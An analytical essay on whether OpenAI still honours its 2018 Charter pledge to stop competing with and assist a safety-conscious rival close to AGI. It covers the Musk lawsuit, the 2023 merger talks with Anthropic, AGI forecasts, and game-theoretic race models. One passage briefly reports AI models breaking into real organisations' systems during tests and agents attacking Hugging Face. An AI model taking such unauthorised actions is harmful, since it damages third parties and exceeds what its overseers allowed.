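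The new statement cannot change OpenAI's obligations to California, because the agreement refers to the Charter. It may still indicate which document managers follow day to day. If they follow only the five new principles, it is harder to believe that the corporation is using the Charter's principles, as OpenAI told both states it would. An attorney general could reasonably ask about this in a regular meeting.

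Altman did include a promise that resembles the pledge. Under resilience, he wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods in which it would "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious problems of alignment, safety or society "before proceeding further with our work".

Altman's statement is broader than the 2018 pledge. It could apply even while OpenAI was in the lead, and it does not require the other laboratory to share OpenAI's values. But Altman said only that OpenAI expects periods of working with other laboratories, whereas the Charter commits it to act. OpenAI would continue after such a period, and the other laboratories would remain its competitors. Altman also gave no example of what would trigger one, while the Charter gives the example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

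Altman explicitly reserved the right to change course in the section on adaptability, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*. He promised there to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard, OpenAI owed the public an explanation if it meant to abandon the pledge, but Altman gave none in the document. He did explain a change of mind about GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI had hesitated to release. He called the hesitation "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading to the company's practice of releasing models in stages.

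The timing may have influenced what Altman included. According to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, the statement appeared two days before opening arguments in Musk's lawsuit, in which OpenAI had to defend its faithfulness to its mission. Altman repeated the mission in the statement and presented large purchases of computing power as a way to achieve it. Renewing the promise to help a competitor might have been awkward for a company planning to go public, but there is no direct evidence of why he left it out.

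### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. The two claims against them that went to trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk argued that he had given $38 million to a charity and that its leaders had turned it into a business for their own benefit. He wanted the restructuring undone, Altman and Brockman removed from their positions, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of aiding the breach.

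Neither claim depended on the pledge. Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had moved away from its nonprofit form, and a company can promise to assist a competitor whether or not it is a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he himself had wanted a profit-making arm under his control. Much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty and the company's history.

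On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said substantial evidence supported it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021.

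After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the organisation had been faithful to its mission and would remain so. The verdict does not establish this, because the court decided only that the claims were late. It also does not free OpenAI from the Charter, because the agreements with the attorneys general did not depend on the lawsuit. A claim that OpenAI had broken the pledge would also have had a different deadline, presumably counted from when the company refused to stop competing rather than from when it created a profit-making arm.

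Musk would have had trouble bringing such a complaint because he now owns a competitor and California's attorney general had already refused his request to sue on the state's behalf. The attorneys general are therefore in the best position to bring one. Musk promised to appeal the verdict to the federal Ninth Circuit, arguing that nobody had ruled on the merits. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal that summer, but it was in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

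## Has the pledge's condition ever been met?

OpenAI's directors are known to have talked to a rival about merging only once, in November 2023, just after the board dismissed Altman. Musk's lawsuit did not test the pledge, but the evidence in it includes sworn accounts of those talks. More recently, writers outside the company have argued that AGI is close enough, and OpenAI's rivals strong enough, for the pledge to apply.

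### The merger talks of November 2023

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, and on Sunday it offered the post of interim chief executive to Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday The Information, a technology news site, reported that the directors had contacted Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, they proposed a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger (*OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, 2023).

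Sutskever, who was then a director, gave a fuller account under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, on a call that weekend, probably on the Saturday. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then spoke to Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were both leaders of Anthropic, and at least one other person. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

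In a post that Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reproduces, Toner called this part of his testimony false. She wrote that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic, and that she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger. In May 2026 the jury in Musk's case heard her recorded testimony. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that she confirmed the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It is unclear whether she meant the merger, the appointment or both.

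Most of these accounts can be reconciled. Amodei could have been interested at first and declined once he saw the obstacles, and Toner could have thought a merger worth considering without supporting it. Sutskever took part in the call with Anthropic, so he is a good witness to what its leaders said there, though, as he admitted, a weaker one to how the contact began. How the other directors felt about the merger is still disputed, and neither side has produced a document that settles it.

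Nobody in these accounts cites the Charter. When asked why he opposed the merger, Sutskever said, "I just didn't want to." Toner (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) and McCauley (The Mendocino Voice, 2026) both testified that concerns about Altman's honesty were among the reasons the directors dismissed him. They did not dismiss him over a rival's lead.

The pledge would not have applied to the merger anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely regarded as the best model available, and six months earlier Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had written that AI could surpass experts in most fields within ten years, rather than the two years mentioned in the pledge. The pledge also called for OpenAI to help another project that was about to succeed, whereas in the 2023 merger OpenAI would have received the help, because its directors were looking for someone to run it.

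The closest anyone came to the pledge's reasoning was in a meeting between the directors and OpenAI's executives. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. When a lawyer asked Sutskever for his own opinion, he said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that the answer at the time was "definitely" no. The Charter rests on a similar idea, since it defines OpenAI's success to include someone else's. But destroying a company does not help a rival build AGI safely, and Toner was not proposing that OpenAI hand over its work in an orderly way.

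The talks also show how hard it would be to carry out a merger under the pledge. Sutskever did not know what Anthropic's practical obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that they concerned the two companies' agreements with investors, which is plausible because Microsoft reportedly obtained a veto over mergers in 2019. According to *The New Yorker*'s investigation, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman had agreed to preserve the merge-and-assist clause before Amodei found the veto that June. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to the article, Altman denied that the veto existed, and Amodei read the provision aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman does not remember this.

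### The argument that the pledge now applies

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." People in the field use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI improves very quickly, often because AI systems help to build better ones. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in their *New Yorker* article that, according to the Charter, this was "arguably the moment" when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with other companies.

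Altman's sentence supports only part of that conclusion. It implies that powerful AI is near but does not identify a rival close to AGI. If OpenAI alone were approaching AGI, the pledge would not require it to do anything.

In the March 2026 essay *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, mlumiste argues that OpenAI technically meets its own triggering condition. The evidence is that Altman's predictions for AGI have shortened to roughly two years, the period in the Charter's example, and that OpenAI's main GPT models rank behind those of Anthropic and Google on current leaderboards. mlumiste uses this to show the gap between OpenAI's founding principles and its economic incentives, and between its marketing and its behaviour.

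The essay reasonably starts with the forecasts of OpenAI's own chief executive, because the Charter does not say whose forecast should count and he has better information than the company's critics do. It would also be hard for OpenAI to argue that AGI is too far away for the pledge to matter while telling investors and senators that AGI is near.

Altman's shortening forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, partly because some of the change is only the passage of time. In May 2025 he expected OpenAI to reach AGI before January 2029, which was at most 44 months away. A two-year forecast in March 2026 points to March 2028. The expected wait fell by up to 20 months, but ten of those months had passed between the two forecasts. Altman also has reasons to sound confident, since he is raising money and recruiting. If his forecasts are partly marketing, as mlumiste suggests, they are good evidence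 of inconsistency but poor evidence that AGI is near.

A leaderboard measures how well models do on tests, and a company can lead one without being close to AGI. The pledge is also to help one project, but mlumiste names two companies ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI joined Anthropic, Anthropic and Google would still be racing, and if Google was only slightly behind, OpenAI's withdrawal would add little time for safety work.

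OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the essay. It published new principles the following month, but Altman did not discuss in them whether a rival was close to AGI.

### Is a rival ahead?

By September 2026 the answer depended on the index used. Epoch AI, a research group, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Astra scored 167 points and Anthropic's newest model 165. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a different selection of tests for its Intelligence Index. On 7 September, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on that index with 53 points. By the end of the month Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which led with 58.

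The best score on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-point gap is worth

2 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.14 years

or about seven weeks. This is only a rough conversion, because companies release models in steps, and a small difference in the choice of tests could remove the gap or reverse it. The two indexes are better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are level than that either is ahead. Six months earlier mlumiste had found OpenAI behind. If the pledge depended on such rankings, OpenAI would have to stop competing and start again several times a year, which cannot be what it intended.

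Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. A laboratory may use its best system internally for months while its rivals have no way to test it. Because the pledge refers to a "project" and not a product, unreleased systems matter more than released ones in judging whether its condition has been met, but outsiders know much less about them.

The pledge's wording also leaves unclear whether another project must be ahead of OpenAI. If "before we do" means before OpenAI comes close to AGI, a level race does not count. If it means before OpenAI has built AGI, Anthropic could satisfy this part of the condition while trailing by two points.

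### Is AGI more likely than not within two years?

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Metaculus, a website where people submit predictions, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and on the "first general AI system". In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their forecasts for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has given odds on an AI system that builds its own successor without human involvement.

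| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2025 | AGI, which he called "a weakly defined term" | Before January 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 (median) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 (median) |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047 (median) |
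| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |

A median date is the date by which forecasters think an event is as likely as not to have happened, so AGI is "more likely than not" within two years if the median falls inside that period. On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 23 August 2028, four weeks outside the two-year period. If the forecast had stayed the same, it would have come inside the period in late August 2026 without any new information. Likewise, Clark's 60% was for the end of 2028, which was more than two and a half years away when he gave the figure but is only two years from the end of December 2026.

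The other forecasts are far from meeting the condition. The Metaculus median for the first general system is six years away because that question requires the system to pass harder tests, including some that need a robot. The medians of 2047 and 2050 are further away, and they apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panellist thought 80% likely. The Institute has said that recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect these dates to move closer, but they would have to move by about two decades to meet the Charter's example.

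None of these definitions matches the Charter's. The Institute's is stricter in that it covers every non-physical occupation, not just most work, and uses the best professionals as its standard. The Charter's may be stricter about physical work, because "economically valuable work" could include building houses and caring for patients. Clark's event, an AI that can do AI research unaided, is narrower than both. It might soon lead to AGI, but someone who expects progress to slow down afterward could accept his odds and still think AGI is far off.

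OpenAI has not made the definition easier to apply. Tech Trenches (2026) reports that Brockman ended the launch briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and that OpenAI left its own test of economic work out of the launch materials. If Brockman meant that OpenAI had built AGI, the pledge would have lapsed, because no rival could come close "before we do". If he meant only that AGI was near, the condition would be closer to being met, at least for any rival level with OpenAI.

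Until 2026, whether OpenAI had reached AGI also affected its finances. Under its contract with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, as Willison recounts, and also OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. The two companies rewrote the deal on 27 April 2026 so that the payments continue to 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology can do, which removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI early. The pledge is one of the few remaining commitments that depend on the definition of AGI.

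Even an agreed date for AGI would not settle the matter, because the Charter's example concerns one project's chance of success. Let q be the probability that somebody builds AGI within two years, and s the probability that, if somebody does, the rival in question succeeds too. The rival then has a better-than-even chance if

q × s > ½

If "success" means being first, two evenly matched laboratories each have about a one-half chance at most, even if AGI within two years is certain. Their chances are lower if Google or others could get there first. On this reading, an even race between OpenAI and Anthropic never triggers the pledge.

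If "success" means building AGI within the two years, even if not first, s could be much higher, since a laboratory seven weeks behind the leader would probably build it soon after the leader did. With s at 0.9, q has to exceed about 56%. Clark's 60%, if applied to AGI, would meet the condition. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI would narrowly miss it, and the other medians would fall far short.

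If OpenAI and Anthropic are about seven weeks apart, someone who thinks that OpenAI will probably build AGI by a certain date should think nearly the same of Anthropic, unless OpenAI has a large advantage that the rankings do not show. Altman's forecast to the Senate runs to the end of Trump's term in January 2029. From late January 2027, that date will be less than two years away. Unless Altman changes his forecast or OpenAI pulls clearly ahead, his statements will then imply that a rival has the chance of success that the Charter gives as an example. OpenAI could answer, correctly, that Altman was using a looser definition of AGI than the Charter's.

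### Is the rival careful enough, and who decides?

Anthropic has the best claim to be the "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" described in the pledge. Former OpenAI employees founded it, and its chief executive had argued for the pledge. In 2023 OpenAI's directors were willing to discuss giving him control of OpenAI, which they probably would not have done if they thought him reckless.

Anthropic's recent conduct is less reassuring. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into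 the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the same month, so OpenAI is in a poor position to object. But the pledge requires the rival to be safety-conscious, and Anthropic may not meet that condition just by being no worse than OpenAI.

The policy change could also be a reason for OpenAI to assist Anthropic. If Anthropic will pause only when it has a significant lead, OpenAI could help give it one by dropping out of the race. This would work only if Google and the other developers were also well behind and Anthropic chose to use the lead for safety. OpenAI could make that use of the lead a term of the "case-by-case agreement" that the Charter mentions.

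It is harder to judge whether the values match, and the people who would judge it have a difficult history with Anthropic's leaders. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to *The New Yorker*. In his 2023 memo for the directors, Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed. Sutskever testified that he did not know Amodei's precise conditions but thought them unfair, and that Altman should have rejected them. Altman and Brockman would now have to decide whether Amodei could be trusted with AGI. Their doubts might be justified, but would also give them a reason to keep competing.

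People who know Anthropic well enough to trust it are suspected of favoring it. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's association with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, its link to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. She also asked about an October 2023 article by Toner that praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. Any director who proposed to assist Anthropic today could expect similar questions.

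Sutskever doubted that the test of values would distinguish much between the candidates. He told the lawyers that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing between candidates would be like choosing between politicians. If he is right, OpenAI and its rivals could almost always find reasons to reject one another.

The nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the corporation's board, would make the formal decision, and the attorneys general could review it only afterwards. OpenAI once had an AGI Readiness Team that worked on a closely related subject. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified that the team studied the risks of AGI and worried about a few companies controlling too much of the technology. OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. OpenAI does not appear to have published any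 assessment of whether a particular rival meets the Charter's description.

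## Can OpenAI hold both positions at once?

OpenAI pledged in 2018 to stop competing and start assisting because it feared a race without time for precautions. Its later call for the United States to win the AI race serves the same purpose only if a larger American lead makes such a race less likely or less dangerous. Whether it does depends on how competitors react to one another, which researchers were modelling before OpenAI existed.

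### A model of a race to build AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race between teams that all want to build the first powerful AI. They described each team with three numbers:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI.
- The safety level, s, is how many precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI succeeds if the team wins. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
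- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds a rival winning. At 0 it does not care who builds a successful AI. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (the Greek letter delta). Let S be the leader's safety level. The rival can still win, but only by dropping its own safety level below S − Δ. If it does, its expected payoff is slightly less than S − Δ, which is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is S × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability S and the rival values that success at 1 − e. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

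S × (1 − e) ≥ S − Δ

which simplifies to

S ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or full safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. They explain that at that level, what the second team would gain by winning does not make up for the extra risk. They suggest that real teams might reach that level gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

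| Case | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Twice the lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the first case, the leader cannot simply decide to be more careful, because the rival would then overtake it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3 and expect a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it let the leader win. If the leader chose 0.25, the rival would have to drop to 0.05 to win, and it would expect a payoff of 0.05 whether it overtook or not.

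### Lowering enmity and widening the lead

The pledge works by lowering enmity. In its Charter, OpenAI defined its mission to include helping others build safe AGI, and a laboratory that truly held that view would hardly mind losing to a careful rival. With enmity at zero, the leader could take every precaution, however small its lead. Race-to-lead advocacy would widen the lead. Since safety depends on the ratio between enmity and the lead, the pledge and the advocacy could in principle reinforce each other, as in the last row of the table.

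But one could also undo the other. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention different levels as a possible refinement. If the levels differ, the enmity of the team behind limits the leader's safety, because only that team has to decide whether to overtake. This suits the pledge, which OpenAI made for the case in which it was behind, but it is awkward for the advocacy. If the United States leads, its developers can be careful without being overtaken only if China does not mind an American victory too much. If American policy doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5.

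If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 79% with five teams, 75% with four, 69% with three and 59% with two, so OpenAI's withdrawal would reduce the risk least in a crowded field. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge and suggest building trust "between nations and groups" to reduce enmity.

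The model's most surprising result is that disaster is less likely when teams know less. With two teams and the same enmity of 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 59% if everyone's capability is known, but about 38% if no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that knows a competitor is close behind cuts its precautions, while a team without that knowledge has no particular reason to. Both of OpenAI's positions rely on such knowledge. The pledge cannot take effect until OpenAI knows that a rival is close to AGI, and in March 2025 Lehane cited DeepSeek's progress when telling the government that the race was close.

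These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a government's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model leaves out much of what happens in real races. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, although careful testing can also produce a better product. Teams cannot steal or sabotage each other's work. The race also ends when one team wins, whereas AI has no endpoint comparable to landing on the Moon, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

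Without an endpoint, the pressure can be weaker or can last longer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, discuss a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead rather than to finish first. They still expect companies to hurry when the gap is small. But they think models of a single contest are, if anything, too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* also does not include time. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models the race with the risk of setbacks and of penalties for unsafe behaviour, found that how soon a team could achieve supremacy matters greatly.

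The model is therefore useful mainly for showing whether a change makes a race safer or more dangerous. A race becomes safer when the trailing competitor is less hostile or further behind. Each of the four main arguments for reconciling OpenAI's positions relies on one of these effects or on the wording of the Charter.

### Companies on one side, countries on the other

OpenAI's pledge was about competition between developers and its later advocacy was about competition between countries, so it could keep both by joining forces with an American competitor while the United States stayed ahead of China. Someone can also hold both views sincerely. Amodei, who argued for the pledge according to his notes, later became one of the most prominent advocates of an American-led advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that he proposed an "entente strategy" in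 a 2024 essay. Allied democracies would build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Countries that refused would face a militarily superior alliance.

This argument shows that the two positions do not contradict each other, but not that they serve the same purpose. An AI system that its developers cannot control is equally dangerous whether they were hurrying to beat Google or to beat China. If an American laboratory skips its tests because it believes a Chinese one is close, the race OpenAI worried about is happening, even if American companies have stopped competing with one another.

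The distinction also gets harder to maintain when a government's policy affects all its companies at once. Faster permits and cheaper electricity would let OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train larger models sooner, while the gaps between them stayed about the same. The companies would reach late-stage development earlier, with no extra time for precautions at that stage.

The two positions would be hard to reconcile if a careful company in an allied country, such as France or Japan, came close to AGI first. The pledge would require OpenAI to help that company overtake every American developer. Lehane's proposals would not have prevented this, since they would have given allies the easiest access to American technology. But he wanted "American-led AI" to prevail, and an American government that had accepted his argument might object to OpenAI's help. OpenAI has not said whether it would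 put its mission or American leadership first.

### A rival with the wrong values

An authoritarian government's programme would probably not count as value-aligned, so competing with one would not break the pledge. The March 2025 submission fits the Charter's promise not to help anyone concentrate power unduly. In it, Lehane listed principles of democratic AI, including that governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

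This is a convincing interpretation of the pledge, but it explains only why OpenAI would refuse to help such a rival, not why it should race one. The company could still support talks with the rival's government, safeguards that both sides could check, or limits on how fast anyone may proceed. Competing becomes the obvious response only if the company thinks that these measures would fail or that the rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. In the race model, the second belief is called high enmity, and it is dangerous in whichever team is behind. If China overtook the United States, American developers who held this belief would have the strongest reason to abandon their precautions.

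The advocacy also changed how OpenAI judged other developers. The pledge required it to consider a particular project's values and safety record, but Lehane's 2025 export tiers sorted developers by country. His reason for judging Chinese companies by their government was that DeepSeek had to comply with government demands for user data and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. If he was right, the intentions of DeepSeek's managers would matter little.

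However, the fear of concentrated power also applies to the American government. The classified models that Lehane wanted it to fund would be used for tasks such as nuclear work and interpreting satellite images. Elections and courts constrain democratic governments, which is a good reason to trust them more, but secrecy makes both less effective. OpenAI did not explain how much control over advanced AI the American government could have before power became too concentrated.

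### The Charter's wish to lead

OpenAI could argue that its 2025 requests for electricity, chips and data followed directly from the Charter's principle of technical leadership. It could defend its call for an American lead the same way, because it is hard for an American company to stay at the frontier if its country cannot supply those resources.

Altman may have believed this from the beginning. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that he told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". The story is second-hand, but if it is true, Altman was already making the argument about China in private when OpenAI wrote its promise to stop competing. The Charter and the advocacy would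 then be parts of one outlook that OpenAI presented to different audiences.

But the Charter's principle is about OpenAI, not the United States. The United States could lead without OpenAI being at the front, and OpenAI could be at the front even if no country were clearly ahead. The principle also justifies leading on the grounds that it would give OpenAI more influence over safety and policy. How well the advocacy fits the Charter therefore depends on how OpenAI uses that influence.

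The 2019 paper by Askell and her co-authors is a good example of what the Charter meant. They used their position as researchers at a leading laboratory to explain how competing companies could avoid cutting corners. They argued that drug companies also profit from being early, but that regulation, liability and customers have raised the lowest level of safety those companies can get away with. They expected AI companies to invest too little in precautions without such pressure. In 2025 OpenAI used its influence to ask for protection from state safety laws and from some of the liability that comes with them.

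Askell and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could discourage innovation or even increase the risk to the public, and that companies might move abroad to avoid national rules. A single federal law that replaced dozens of state laws could be consistent with their paper. A voluntary federal programme is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the least careful company can decline to take part. The Charter's leadership principle therefore supports OpenAI's requests for infrastructure much better than its requests about regulation.

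### A lead as time for safety

The most important argument is that the United States can be careful only if it is well ahead. Aschenbrenner made it in *Situational Awareness*, where he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and electricity and warned that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. On this view, a national lead serves the pledge's purpose better than the pledge itself, because one company's promise cannot slow down China.

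The race model supports part of this argument, because a larger lead allows the leader to be safer. Anthropic's policy of pausing only when it has a significant lead also suggests that companies are more willing to be cautious when they are well ahead.

A company can pause for safety work and stay in first place only if the pause is shorter than its lead over its nearest competitor. Suppose the leading American laboratory is a year ahead of the best Chinese one but only a month ahead of another American laboratory. If the leader takes three months for extra tests, it loses first place to the American rival, however far behind China is. The leader can use its lead over China for those tests without falling behind only if the second American company also waits, either by agreement or because the law requires it.

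In OpenAI's 2025 proposals, Lehane wanted participation in federal testing to be voluntary, and neither he nor Altman suggested that American companies should agree on when to slow down. The 2018 pledge would at least have removed one of the competitors that prevent the leader from using its lead time.

A government that wants to win may also use its lead to move faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should regulate as little as possible because its main objective is to outrun its adversary. The paper argues that officials and companies use national security to weaken both domestic and international rules. Someone who holds that belief has no obvious point at which to stop, because safety rules seem to cause too much delay when the lead is small, and when it is large, the same person can credit the absence of rules for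 the success.

Aschenbrenner could answer that a lead at least creates the option of being careful, even if nobody is sure to use it. This is true, but the size of the option depends on how fast the country behind is moving. The time that a lead provides is

time = lead ÷ rival's speed

If China's best model is 5 points behind on some scale and improves by 10 points a year, the United States could stop for six months before China caught up. If American efforts to get ahead caused China to double its spending and speed, the same lead would last three months, and the United States would need a 10-point lead to be able to stop for six. A lead also lasts less time if a rival can steal the results.

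Many people who want to win the race assume that AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a country about to lose would have a strong reason to sabotage the leader's data centres or even go to war before the leader reached AGI. That reason would grow stronger as the lead became larger and more visible. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes experts who disagree over whether the competitive race itself or the uncertain period before AGI poses the greatest risk. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage has to weigh the time gained by leading against the chance that a rival will sabotage or attack the leader.

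Former OpenAI employees have drawn different conclusions from similar experience. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted democratic countries to stay ahead, whereas Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, opposed treating AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, later published a scenario with several colleagues in which the United States and China race to AGI. He meant it as a prediction, not a recommendation, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. The dispute is largely over what a government in a race would do with a lead, since someone who expects it to slow down when necessary has good reason to want one.

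### Whether talk of a race helps to start one

Researchers were worrying about describing AI development as a race before OpenAI wrote the Charter. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of that language as well as the risks of an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were concerned that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely, and they considered other ways of framing AI development that might encourage collaboration. They did not claim that talk of a race was baseless. When they wrote the paper in November 2017, research groups were already competing for a limited number of experts, and China had announced its goals for AI.

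Askell and colleagues gave a more exact account of how words could matter. A company has to decide whether to be careful without being certain that its rival will be. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival being careful. The company should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if only the company is careful, c if only the rival is careful, and d if neither is. For illustration, let a be 10, b 0, c 8 and d 4. The condition then becomes 10p > 4p + 4, so the company should be careful if it is more than two-thirds confident in its rival. At 70% confidence it would be. If hostile statements reduced its confidence to 60%, it would start to cut corners, although nothing about the technology or the rival's behaviour had changed. The rival would notice and lose confidence in turn.

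Askell and colleagues call this a negative spiral of trust and advise against "unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric about AI development", which could become self-fulfilling. OpenAI published this warning five years before Altman wrote that AI had only two possible futures. The spiral can happen only if a developer gains more by being careful alongside a careful rival than by cheating it. If it gains more by cheating, no amount of trust will keep it careful, and only something like a law or a penalty can change the outcome.

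By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the fullest statement of the argument, which holds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the stronger versions of the story come almost exclusively from the West, and that many of its promoters benefit from investment and permissive regulation. The actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If so, OpenAI's advocacy drew attention away from the race that its pledge addressed.

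An article in Transformer, an AI news publication, gives evidence about China's intentions, based on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI in existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. On AGI, the latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not tried to centralise the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would probably need to do. Chinese officials compare AI with steam engines and electricity, and several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI.

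This is better evidence about official priorities than about what Chinese companies could achieve. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although Chinese developers spend far less than American ones. Governments can also change their plans or keep part of them secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore claims only that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", but adds that China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that it is.

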